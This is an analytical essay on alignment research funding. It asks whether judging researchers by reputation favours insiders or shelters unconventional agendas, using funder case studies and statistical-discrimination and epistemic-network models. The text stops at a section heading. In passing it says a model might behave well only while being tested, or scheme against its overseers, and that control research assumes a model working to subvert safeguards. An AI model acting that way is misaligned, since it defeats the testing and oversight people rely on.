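# Does Funding Alignment Researchers on Reputation Favor Insiders or Protect Unconventional Work?

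## How alignment funders judge people by reputation, and what the dispute is about

AI alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Many alignment researchers work at AI companies. Most others work at non-profits, in universities or alone, and a small number of philanthropic funders pay for much of their work. Several of these funders decide largely on what they already know about an applicant: the posts and papers they have read, the opinions of people they trust, and the applicant's standing among other researchers. Critics say this favors a small social and online network, while defenders say it lets researchers pursue ideas a review panel would reject.

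Each side makes a claim about who gets money now and who would get it under another method, so evidence can support or weaken that claim. Judging people by reputation makes more sense once one sees how hard alignment projects are to review.

### Why reviewers have no common yardstick

Elsewhere in machine learning, reviewers can usually check whether a new system beats the old one on a public benchmark. An alignment researcher has to show that something will not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives the example of a model that passes a test 99.9% of the time. That is an excellent result for most purposes, but for alignment the other 0.1% is what matters. Even a pass may mislead, since a model could behave well only while being tested. Navaie also reviewed ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside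 audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. This was a small pilot with one reader, and its result is compatible with up to 28% of alignment papers citing such a check. Still, someone reviewing a grant proposal in this field can't count on anyone having checked the work it builds on.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research is hard to judge because it lacks feedback. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful model will act against people by giving it the chance to do serious harm. They study proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, class this as a task without clear criteria, at which human judgment is systematically flawed. They say the same of choosing between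 research directions, which is a large part of a grantmaker's job. They are worried about handing such work to AI agents, but they argue that the errors arise whoever does it. Many 19th-century physicists believed in an ether that carried light, until experiments and Einstein's theory forced them to drop it. In alignment, a mistaken belief might be corrected only after a company had released a dangerous system.

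Reviewers also disagree about the goal. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three ideals of alignment: a system that reliably does the task its developers set, one that does not worsen harmful social trends, and one that does not pursue its own goals against human interests, which they call takeover avoidance. Progress on one can set back another. A project that makes language models state fewer falsehoods looks good to a reviewer who worries about misinformation, but one who worries about takeover may object because it makes models more competent, and so perhaps better at scheming against their overseers. Jha and colleagues want major conferences to set up separate reviewer pools. Their argument is conceptual, and they leave open how often such conflicts occur in practice.

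People who share the worry about takeover also disagree among themselves. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogs the field's agendas and the assumptions behind many of them. Researchers who correct a model's outputs step by step assume, among other things, that a model will find it hard to deceive its trainers at the first attempt. Researchers in "control" suppose that the model is already misaligned and working to subvert its safeguards, and ask how to get useful work out of it anyway. A plan that makes sense under the first assumption can waste money under the second. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a poll on research priorities in AI reliability and security, respondents disagreed most about how to implement safety mechanisms. They also differed widely on several foundational topics, particularly on whether researchers could make progress on them at all.

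So a panel's average score for an alignment proposal depends a good deal on which schools the panelists come from. A funder who distrusts that average has a reason to judge the researcher instead.

### From the written plan to the person

Project review means deciding a grant mainly on the merits of a written plan, usually with several reviewers scoring it. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with partners, comes close to this, though it also considers the team. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team capability, then invited 101 full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board considered those, and 60 projects received funding.

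Reputation-based funding means deciding a grant mainly on what the evaluator already knows about the applicant from past writing, references and community standing. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* (2026), by an anonymous grantmaker who gives away a private donor's money, describes a nearly pure case. The grantmaker has tended to prefer "people I have seen doing good things in the wild" to people with good applications, and likes to back very capable people who are still confused about what to do. The grantmaker still gives applications a little weight, reading them and having a short call with most people before paying.

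Other programs fall in between. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, has considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page says open calls will come later. Once a researcher is nominated, the funding decision may still depend on their plan.

Judging by reputation is easily confused with a separate matter, how many evaluators have to agree. Under a champion rule, one enthusiastic evaluator is enough for a grant, whatever the others think. Regranting goes further and gives chosen individuals their own budgets to grant from alone. Neither requires judging by reputation, since a champion can back a stranger because of a written plan. Requiring unanimity doesn't rule it out either, since a whole committee can vote for an old friend. When a regrantor funds an odd project by someone they know, the project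 may have been funded because nobody else could veto it, and the personal connection may have mattered little.

### What an evaluator learns from a reputation

The word "reputation" bundles three kinds of information, and they are not equally good.

Known reasoning is the thinking an evaluator has seen from an applicant in posts, papers or conversation before the application. It bears most directly on research ability. An evaluator who has watched someone drop a favorite idea after two years of criticism has learned something that a ten-page plan can't show, even if the evaluator doesn't share that person's agenda. But the evaluator has to have come across the reasoning and be able to follow it. Much of the relevant reading happens on LessWrong, a public forum, and on its selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that a writer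 needs "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and that working on alignment professionally is not sufficient. A professor who publishes at conferences may have reasoned in public for decades without any of these evaluators reading their work.

References let a funder draw on what other people know. On Manifund, a platform that hosts regranting, Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young AI safety group in Sydney, and described the updated assessment behind the grant as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Relying on colleagues takes little effort and will often be accurate, but if three referees all formed their view from the same fourth person, the evaluator may count one piece of evidence as three. A commenter on *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argued that a funder who looks for neglected projects and ignores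 other funders' opinions will overrate its grantees, because other funders rejected some of them for real faults that it missed. The commenter added that a funder who defers too much counts the same evidence twice, and saw no solution except to work out the right amount of deference case by case.

Community standing is what the field at large thinks of a person, as reflected in their jobs, earlier grants, invitations and general reputation. It can help funders judge honesty and reliability, which matter when money goes to an individual with no institution to answer for them. It is least useful for predicting the person's next piece of research. A grant also raises a person's standing, which helps them get the next grant.

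In the forum discussion *Alignment Fellowship*, one participant advised a donor either to find a trusted person who could pick researchers "much better than a popularity contest" or to choose researchers directly, based on the donor's own reading and observation.

An insider is an applicant whom the evaluators, or people they trust, already know personally or through their writing, so an unemployed blogger can be one. An applicant without such a connection is an outsider, even if they are a tenured professor. Insiders appeal to evaluators partly because they are easier to vet. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was screening applicants for a new team, told Transformer that with someone familiar "it's just so much easier", whereas a stranger from the internet needs checking. He was describing hiring, but a grantmaker with a long queue also has to check strangers.

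How hard it is to become an insider depends on what information the funder uses. Anyone can start posting on LessWrong, but getting references from people the funder trusts takes longer and may require moving to Berkeley.

### The main funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest alignment funder. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by one of its staff, expected roughly $1 billion of AI grants that year from Good Ventures, its main funding partner. The post describes three ways of working: considering proposals, renewing and enlarging past grants, and deciding what new organization should exist and then finding a founder. Coefficient Giving has published a call for technical-safety proposals that describes what it is looking for in each research area, which is project review, at least in design. The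 staff member also reports that the organization closed one of its calls as it shifted toward headhunting founders. That shift probably moves it toward the reputation end of the scale, since grantmakers can only headhunt people they have heard of or can get a recommendation for.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds, mainly for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It uses the S-Process, in which evaluators state how much they value funding each applicant and an algorithm divides the money among their choices. The evaluators change each round. There were twelve in 2025, and SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine, including Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz, both well-known writers on AI risk, and Irene Solaiman and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who worked on a separate fairness track. Applicants submit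 written applications, so their plans count, but to be guaranteed consideration they first need a small grant from one of a set of "trusted individuals" whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks. Standing also matters for evaluators. An occasional SFF evaluator, commenting on the Coefficient Giving recruiting post, described the temporary evaluators as people who have "been in the community a while".

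The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was much smaller, with a little under $35 million in grants since 2017, but it took applications from individuals at any time and was often a project's first funder. It closed in August 2026, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* says that it no longer takes applications or donations. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, speaking only for himself. Other grantmakers had started large programs in the areas the LTFF funded, and its managers had other work that they thought more valuable. The fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism, also bore legal and reputational risk from some of the grants Parikh liked best, such as grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy. Parikh had begun to take those risks into account when deciding what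 the fund would consider.

Parikh's remaining reason is that full-time grantmakers spend little time in contact with research or with building organizations, seldom develop a deep understanding of any one area, and so struggle to gain conviction about overlooked or "low status" ideas. The LTFF therefore relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work the fund wanted to support, and a minority of it making grants. This is a reason to think that judgment by working researchers might protect unusual ideas, but it comes from the fund's own lead, who offers no comparison with a fund that worked differently. Working researchers in a small field will also often know the applicants, so this arrangement needs rules on recusal, in which an evaluator with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision, and disclosure, in which the evaluator declares the conflict but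 still takes part.

Parikh argued against keeping the name and hiring a new team because the record is "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and new people should earn their own. EA Funds likewise called the fund's identity "tightly bound to the individuals running the fund" when it launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with full-time staff. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can, which assesses funds for donors, will not carry its evaluation of the LTFF over to the successor because the team and scope have changed. Some of the LTFF's record might have passed to a new team if the fund had used a written scoring scheme, but there was apparently little of that kind to hand over. In a comment on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one respondent guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates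 for 5–20% of grants. That does not show that reputation decided the others, since a manager can study a plan closely without putting numbers on it.

The outgoing managers will still direct about three quarters of the remaining money, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that runs on the S-Process. So the people who made the LTFF's decisions have largely moved elsewhere. The big funders have also overlapped: EA Funds acknowledged in an earlier update that the LTFF and Open Philanthropy had historically shared staff, including the LTFF's chair at the time, and that both were trying to become more separate. An applicant whom one funder's evaluators didn't know therefore couldn't count on a fully independent evaluation from the other.

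### The two claims

Critics claim that reputation-based funding produces entrenchment, meaning that past standing raises the chance of later funding by more than the quality of the work warrants. If they are right, insiders should be more likely to win grants than outsiders of equal quality. The weakest insiders who get money should also do worse research than the weakest outsiders who do, because the outsiders had to clear a higher bar. And people who barely won an early grant should later receive more funding than people who barely lost, by more than any difference in their work can explain. A list of grants that go mostly to insiders does not show entrenchment, because funders may have got to know those people through their good work.

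Defenders claim that reputation-based funding shelters heterodox agendas, meaning that it funds them when project review would have refused. A heterodox agenda is a research program that most reviewers in some stated group think is misguided. If the claim is right, a panel from that group, given written plans for everything a reputation-based funder supports, would place some of them below its cut-off, and those projects would lose their funding if the funder switched to project review. Evidence that the researchers could easily win ordinary academic grants for the same work would count against the claim. Even if the claim is right, the practice is good only if some of the sheltered agendas are worth funding, and a panel's refusals will often be correct.

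The claim that funding on reputation protects unconventional work is easier to test than the claim that it favors insiders. One can test the first by showing research plans to a panel, but testing the second requires a measure of research quality. Alignment has no agreed measure, which is much of the reason funders turned to reputation.

They are also compatible. Take academic machine learning as the reference group, suppose that all the applicants are equally able, and compare the two methods in their pure forms:

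| | Agenda orthodox to academic reviewers | Agenda heterodox to academic reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Both methods fund it | Reputation-based funding supports it; project review refuses it (shelter) |
| Outsider | Project review funds it; reputation-based funding misses it (entrenchment) | Both methods refuse it |

A fund can protect unconventional insiders and still miss outsiders of every kind. Defenders who cite an unconventional project that got money and critics who cite a capable stranger the fund turned down are therefore not answering each other, because the first case belongs in the top right cell and the second in the bottom row. The bottom right cell deserves more attention than it usually gets, since the outsider there loses to an insider whose agenda is just as unconventional and whose work is no better. That should concern anyone who values reputation-based funding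 for the sake of unconventional ideas.

Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, makes a stronger criticism that does contradict the defenders' claim. It argues that a few ideas can come to dominate the field when funders and researchers live and work so close together. On this view, reputation narrows the range of research agendas. Whether it does depends on whose orthodoxy is meant.

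Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal whom Transformer interviewed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The idea is elementary to people who fund work on AI takeover. But experts who haven't heard of an idea haven't rejected it, and 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Alignment is probably less unorthodox to academics than it was, though particular research agendas within it may still be unorthodox.

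A funder who backs such an agenda may thus be sheltering it from academic reviewers while following the consensus of its own circle. This is useful if the academics are wrong, but less so than defenders sometimes suggest, because it doesn't protect agendas that the funder's own circle thinks misguided. The anonymous grantmaker in *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* doesn't mind projects that look weird to people with little context, and supports theory that might hold even for systems far beyond human ability. But the grantmaker mostly rules out evaluations of dangerous capabilities, control research and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), calling them "mostly harmful to fund". With rare exceptions, an interpretability researcher who applies there can expect to be rejected, as the theorist might be by an academic panel.

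## What simple models predict

A funder who thinks an agenda is harmful will turn down everyone who works on it. But outsiders can also lose to insiders just because the evaluator knows less about them, even if the evaluator has no opinion on their agendas, likes both groups equally and reasons correctly. A small model shows how large this effect can be and why it is easy to mistake for favoritism.

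### An evaluator with no favorites

Suppose research quality, q, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among both insiders and outsiders. The evaluator sees only an estimate, y = q + u, where u is a random error with mean 0. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for insiders, whose posts the evaluator has read for years, and 1.5 for outsiders. The evaluator funds applicants whose expected quality, given the estimate, exceeds 1. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the errors for alignment funders.

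A sensible evaluator will adjust the estimate toward the average, because part of any very high estimate is probably luck, and will adjust it more when the estimate is noisier. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) gives the standard formula. When the average is zero, expected quality equals the estimate y times its reliability, which is Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)). Reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for insiders and 1 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.31 for outsiders.

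An insider therefore needs an estimate above 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, and an outsider needs one above 3.25. Insiders' estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.12, so their threshold is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean and about 13% of them exceed it. Outsiders' estimates are also normally distributed, but with a standard deviation of √3.25, or 1.80, so their threshold is 1.80 standard deviations above the mean and only 3.6% exceed it.

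An excellent researcher with a quality of 2 is better than about 98% of applicants. As an insider, this person gets the grant unless the error is below −0.75, which is 1.5 standard deviations below zero, so the chance of success is 93%. As an outsider, the same person needs an error above 1.25, which is 0.83 standard deviations above zero, so the chance is 20%.

| | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
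| Reliability of the estimate | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Estimate needed for a grant | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Share of applicants who get a grant | 13% | 3.6% |
| Chance of a grant at quality 2 | 93% | 20% |
| Chance of a grant at quality 0 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Average quality of grantees | 1.45 | 1.22 |

Being known helps strong applicants and slightly hurts average ones, whom the evaluator can recognize as average.

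Economists call this statistical discrimination, an idea Edmund Phelps introduced in 1972. Fang and Moro (2010) separate two versions of it in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*. In one, employers correctly believe that a group is less productive on average. In the other, the groups are equally productive but employers read one group's signals less accurately, as the evaluator does here.

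Aigner and Cain noticed that unequal accuracy alone doesn't lower a group's average pay. If employers hire everyone and pay each worker their expected productivity, they underpay the best workers in the group they judge less accurately and overpay the worst, and the two cancel out. With a cut-off, the two no longer cancel out, because employers don't hire the workers at the bottom, who would have been overpaid. In their extreme example, employers want only above-average workers, judge one group perfectly and can't judge the other at all. They hire half of the first group and nobody from the second. Aigner and Cain thought this case fitted college admissions better than the labor market. Grants also look more like admissions, since most applicants get nothing.

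The insiders' advantage also grows as funders become more selective. Raising the bar from 1 to 2 means about 1.3% of insiders and 0.016% of outsiders would get grants, which increases the ratio from under 4 to 1 to roughly 80 to 1. Cornell and Welch proved a general version of this result in 1996. Fang and Moro explain that as the number of applicants per place rises, the chance that the better-known group takes every place approaches one. So a funder whose budget grows faster than its pool of applicants should become more open to outsiders, even if its attitude toward them doesn't change.

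These results assume that the evaluator knows how uncertain their estimates are. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) considers decision makers who don't realize that their estimates are noisier for one group. If the evaluator in the example took every estimate at face value and funded everyone with an estimate above 1.25, 24% of outsiders would get grants, compared with 13% of insiders, and the funded outsiders would have an average quality of only 0.7. An evaluator who is won over by impressive applications from strangers makes this mistake, so some caution toward strangers is correct.

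Applicants may also adjust their effort to their odds. In Lundberg and Startz's model, also in Fang and Moro's survey, workers invest in their own skills before employers judge them. An extra unit of quality raises an outsider's expected quality by only 0.31, against 0.8 for an insider, so outsiders have less reason to improve and may end up worse. But in that model employers pay everyone in proportion to expected quality. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, study a contest for a fixed prize. They find that when the prize is large and effort is equally hard for everyone, candidates from the noisier group work harder and win more than their share. If effort is harder for one group, that difference overwhelms the effect of noise. Effort probably is harder for an outsider with a full-time job and no research colleagues, which would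 leave insiders ahead.

In the model, insiders can beat outsiders of equal quality, as critics of reputation-based alignment funding predict, even when evaluators show no favoritism. Telling evaluators to be fairer would not help a strong outsider who loses out this way, but giving them better information about outsiders would.

### Why average success is the wrong comparison

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for bias by looking at results. If loans to one group are repaid more often, the bank was probably demanding more from that group. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, mentions a case from early-stage investing in which, among startups that had interested one male investor, those led by women did better than those led by men. One could try to run the same test on alignment grants by comparing the average success of funded insiders and funded outsiders.

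That comparison can mislead because an average includes people far above the bar. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, imagine a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers from the other 64%, even though the bank applies the same rule to both, because the first group has more very safe borrowers. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that it could produce misleading results in records of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina.

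In the grant model, the funder requires an expected quality of 1 from both insiders and outsiders. Funded insiders then have an average quality of 1.45 and funded outsiders 1.22, which could be misread as a sign that the funder favored outsiders. If the funder instead favors insiders by lowering their bar to 0.75, it supports 20% of them, and their average quality falls to 1.25. That is still slightly above the outsiders' average, so comparing the averages would not reveal the bias.

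The bias shows up among marginal grantees, those who only just got a grant. If both groups face the same bar, the marginal insider and the marginal outsider each have an expected quality of 1. A lower bar for insiders reduces the marginal insider's expected quality to 0.75 and leaves the marginal outsider's at 1. The critics' prediction therefore has to be about the weakest grantees in each group.

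Gaebler and Goel offer a partial substitute for when nobody can identify the margin. They conclude that a group faces a higher bar only if it both gets fewer grants (or loans) and does better with them. They prove that this test can't mislead under a condition that usually requires the two groups to be about equally easy to judge, which insiders and outsiders are not. In the example, the test misses a funder's moderate favoritism toward insiders, because insiders get more grants and also do better with them. Funded outsiders would do better only if the insiders' bar fell to about 0.7. If a funder's records showed outsiders winning fewer grants and producing better work, that would be strong evidence of favoritism, provided the two applicant pools were about equally able, but the opposite result would be very weak evidence either way.

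Finding the margin is also hard in practice. Someone would have to know which applications were close calls, then grade the resulting work without knowing who did it. The LTFF seems to have put numbers on few of its grants, so its close calls would be hard to identify. Another approach, which Gaebler and Goel credit to earlier work on discrimination, uses the near-random assignment of cases to decision makers. If some evaluators are lenient and others strict, the marginal applicants are those whom only the lenient evaluators fund. This approach doesn't currently work for regranting because regrantors choose whom to consider.

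### Small first grants and rare successes

In the models so far, the evaluator makes one yes-or-no decision. A small first grant lets the evaluator learn more before committing a larger sum. Aigner and Cain mention a similar idea for workers, who could accept a trial-period wage to prove themselves.

Suppose the funder gives a small grant to any outsider with an expected quality above 0.5, and that seeing the resulting work is as informative as knowing an insider. About 18% of outsiders get the small grant, including 60% of those with a quality of 2. The evaluator then combines the old and new estimates and applies the usual bar of 1 for a full grant. An outsider of quality 2 gets a full grant about 58% of the time, up from 20%. But many small grants go to people who never get a full one. The improvement also depends on a few months of work being informative, which is less likely for theoretical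 research that takes years to produce results.

The model also assumes that the funder cares only about expected quality. Many philanthropists say they would accept a lot of failures for one great success, and that preference favors people they know little about. After the evaluator sees the estimate, the remaining uncertainty about quality has a standard deviation of 0.45 for an insider and 0.83 for an outsider. At the bar, where both have an expected quality of 1, the outsider has an 11.5% chance of being better than 2, and the insider has a 1.3% chance.

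If each extra unit of quality makes the work about 2.7 times as valuable, the funder should rank applicants by expected quality plus half the remaining variance. If insiders still need an expected quality of 1, outsiders now need only 0.75, and the share of outsiders who get grants rises from 3.6% to 8.7%. Some of the apparent conflict between spending carefully and being open to outsiders therefore comes from ranking applicants by expected quality alone.

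A cautious funder should do the opposite. Aigner and Cain used the same mathematics with the sign reversed, for employers who dislike risk and so place a lower value on a group whose ability they can't judge well. They doubted that this explained large pay gaps, partly because less cautious rivals would bid for the undervalued workers. Alignment has few large funders, so such competition is weaker. Caution also has a legitimate basis in this field, because some funders think certain projects do harm, and a bad outcome could then be worse than a wasted grant.

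### The argument for shelter, step by step

Defenders of reputation-based funding rely on three premises:

1. Reviewers from rival schools rate a heterodox agenda lower than it deserves.
2. An evaluator can recognize a researcher's ability without endorsing the agenda.
3. The people who judge ability don't mark the researcher down for the agenda.

If all of these conditions hold, a funder who backs able people will support some agendas that project reviewers would reject, including some that deserve funding.

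Because schools disagree, reviewers may undervalue agendas from rival schools, but one rejection is poor evidence of this. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Many rejections were therefore bad luck. To show that reviewers are rejecting an agenda, its defenders need a pattern of low scores from reviewers of one school, preferably alongside high scores from another.

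Evaluators can most easily judge a researcher's ability separately from their agenda when there is finished work to look at. A reader can admire a proof or a well-designed experiment and still think the larger program is doomed. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that reviewing completed work encourages scientists to take risks, and a reputation for good reasoning is partly such a review. But choosing what to work on is also a research skill, arguably the most important one in a field with so little feedback. An evaluator who is confident that an agenda can't work has some reason to doubt the judgment of the person who chose it. Evaluators can therefore separate ability from agenda only partly, and less so the more confident they are that the agenda will fail.

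The premise that judges of ability don't penalize the agenda is the weakest of the three, because people in the field tend to give more standing to those who agree with them. Suppose an insider's community pursues one set of ideas, and working on another lowers the insider's standing by one unit, whatever the quality of the work. If the funder takes standing as a measure of ability, an insider of quality 2 is treated like one of quality 1, which is below the bar of 1.25, and the chance of a grant falls from 93% to 31%. With a penalty of about 1.2 units, the insider would do no better than a complete stranger.

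A funder who knows the size of the penalty can add it back, which is why Aigner and Cain treat a known constant bias in a test as harmless. But a funder who shares the community's view won't see a penalty. Asking more people doesn't help much either, because averaging reduces the errors that evaluators make independently but not the ones they share. According to Arbuzov, k evaluators whose biases have a correlation of ρ reduce bias only as much as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent evaluators would. For twelve evaluators and a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Random noise still falls to 29% of one evaluator's, so the funder becomes much more confident while remaining nearly as biased. A funder with twelve warm references from one Berkeley circle is in a somewhat similar position.

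The bias can also perpetuate itself. In Arbuzov's model of a team that hires its own replacements, even a modest preference for one's own type can make an early majority last. Alignment funders that recruit evaluators from past grantees have the same structure, though Arbuzov presents the effect as a possible mechanism and doesn't measure it in any real team.

The argument that reputation-based funding protects unconventional work is strongest when funders judge researchers by reasoning they have read themselves, and weakest when they rely on standing in the community. References can protect unconventional work or favor insiders, depending on whether the referee was impressed by the researcher's reasoning or by their conclusions.

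### What one enthusiastic reviewer can do

A champion rule offers another way to protect heterodox agendas, and it needs no information about the applicant at all. Suppose five reviewers score two written plans out of ten, and there is money for one:

| | Reviewer scores | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual plan | 9, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Conventional plan | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |

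The conventional plan wins easily if the funder averages the reviewers' scores, but the unusual plan wins under a champion rule, which goes by the highest score. This difference doesn't depend on reputation, because the reviewers could have scored both plans without seeing the applicants' names.

Now suppose the same five people score the researchers' reputations instead. One thinks the unusual researcher is brilliant, and four think nobody with good judgment would pursue that agenda. The scores are again 9, 3, 2, 3, 3, and the researcher loses again under averaging. The unusual project's protection comes from the decision rule, whether the evaluators are judging a plan or a person. The S-Process works partly like a champion rule.

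The protection depends on who sits on the panel. If one evaluator in ten in the wider field likes an agenda, five evaluators drawn at random will include at least one supporter 41% of the time, and twelve will 72% of the time. If the funder draws all twelve from a circle where nobody likes the agenda, the chance is zero.

Champion rules also lead to mistakes, because the highest of several scores is more likely than the others to be an overestimate. Arbuzov connects this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overrates the item. If reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of five scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. A 9 among 3s may come from the only reviewer who understood the plan, the only one who misread it, or a friend of the applicant. An insider needs several friends on the panel to be safe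 under averaging but only one under a champion rule, so the rule that best protects unusual projects is also the most exposed to personal favors.

### Early luck that lasts

The signal model covers a single round of grants, but small differences can grow over several rounds. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, and how that recognition brings them resources for further work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Sociologists call the general process cumulative advantage, and researchers have since measured it in other sciences.

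Suppose two outsiders each have a quality of 1. One gets a lucky estimate and wins a grant, and the other doesn't. Funders get to know the winner, so their error in judging that person falls to 0.5. If evaluators start afresh in the next round, the winner has a 31% chance of a grant and the loser has a 7% chance, even though they are equally good and nobody favored either of them in either round.

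Merton's process can also involve overvaluation. If evaluators treat the earlier grant as an achievement and add half a unit to the winner's estimate, the winner's chance rises to 69%. Only this extra increase reflects a mistaken belief about the winner. A study that found narrow winners pulling ahead of narrow losers would show that early luck matters, but showing overvaluation would again require examining the quality of the marginal grants in the later round.

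### Spreading researchers across agendas

Everything above concerns individual applicants, but a funder also shapes how a field divides its effort. A grant that looks second-best on its own may be the right one to make if no one else is doing that work.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher set out this problem in 1990, assuming that a community wants to maximize its chance of solving a problem and that each extra person working on a method adds less than the one before. For example, suppose n researchers on a promising agenda have a 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance of success, and n researchers on a less promising one have a 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) chance, independently of each other. If ten researchers all choose the better agenda, they have a 60% chance of success. If three of them move to the other one, the chance that at least one agenda succeeds rises to 70%. A panel that ranks each proposal by its own promise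 would keep all ten on the better agenda.

Kitcher found that scientists who want credit may spread out across methods without being told to, because each has a smaller chance of earning credit with a crowded method. This incentive may be weaker for alignment researchers, since a few funders pay most of them and those funders' opinions matter more than being first. Kitcher's argument supports funding a range of agendas, but it doesn't imply that reputation is a good way to choose them.

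Kevin Zollman, also a philosopher, modeled how communication affects this spread. His scientists choose between two methods with unknown success rates. Each uses whichever method currently looks better, then updates by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. When everyone is linked to everyone, a run of misleading results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, after which nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer links settle on the right answer more often but take longer. Stubborn initial beliefs help in the same way, but scientists who are both poorly connected and very stubborn never stop disagreeing.

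Alignment funders and researchers who live close together and read the same forum resemble Zollman's densely linked community. A funder who ignores the others' opinions, or keeps backing one researcher through years of criticism, adds the independence or stubbornness that such a community lacks. This is the best theoretical case for a loyal patron. But *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) finds that the benefit of less communication is mostly confined to hard problems, where the methods' success rates are difficult to tell apart. Alignment probably is hard in this sense, but it also produces few of the steady, clear results that Zollman's scientists learn from, so a mistaken patron might never find out. Zollman's main historical example is the long neglect of the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which he blamed on one influential study from 1954. *Rethinking the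 history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) challenges that account.

Kitcher's and Zollman's models have no funder, but Avin's model in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* does. His computer model places possible projects on a landscape where similar projects are close together and height represents value. When scientists finish a project, they try to move to the best neighboring one and apply for money again, competing with newcomers who start at random places. Grants last two to seven years, the simulation runs for fifty, and about one application in five succeeds. Reviewers can see a project's value only if it is within two steps of one that someone has already worked on.

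Avin compared five ways of choosing:

- an ideal funder who sees the true value of every project;
- peer review, which picks the best projects that reviewers can see;
- a lottery;
- "oldboys", which keeps paying the original scientists and admits nobody new;
- "triage", which splits the money between the best visible projects and a lottery among the invisible ones.

On large maps, the lottery and triage produced more valuable research than peer review or oldboys. In the version of the model where discoveries made nearby projects less novel and opened up new areas elsewhere, the lottery and triage did about as well as the ideal funder. Peer review and oldboys gave a lot of money to people who already had grants, and did comparatively badly in the long run because newcomers were more likely to be in unexplored areas. Letting reviewers see further helped peer review, but triage still did better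 even when reviewers could see four or five steps away.

The model partly supports both critics and defenders of reputation-based funding. Oldboys is pure entrenchment, as critics fear, and peer review misses projects unlike anything already funded, much as defenders say. But the remedy in the model is to let in newcomers at random, which is nearly the opposite of funding people one knows. A reputation-based funder could still copy triage by setting aside part of its budget for strangers.

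Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, calls such models "fairly abstract (by necessity)". His scientists are all equally skilled, and he accepts that the results don't extend to funders who choose people rather than projects. The model therefore leaves out the main reason people give for funding on reputation, which is that some researchers are much better than others and people who know them can tell. It can't show how much harm a closed circle does in alignment, because that depends on how much more skilled its members are than the people outside it.

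## What applicants, researchers and grantmakers report

How much harm a closed circle does depends partly on how evaluators form their opinions and who applies to them. People who have sought or made alignment grants can describe this from experience, but they can't say how often it happens. In the earlier model, even the evaluator with no favorites rejected 80% of excellent outsiders and 7% of excellent insiders, so capable people would have stories of rejection whether or not evaluators played favorites. Testimony is most useful when it describes a step in the process that applicants wouldn't see, or when it goes against the speaker's own side's interests.

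### The charge, and who makes it

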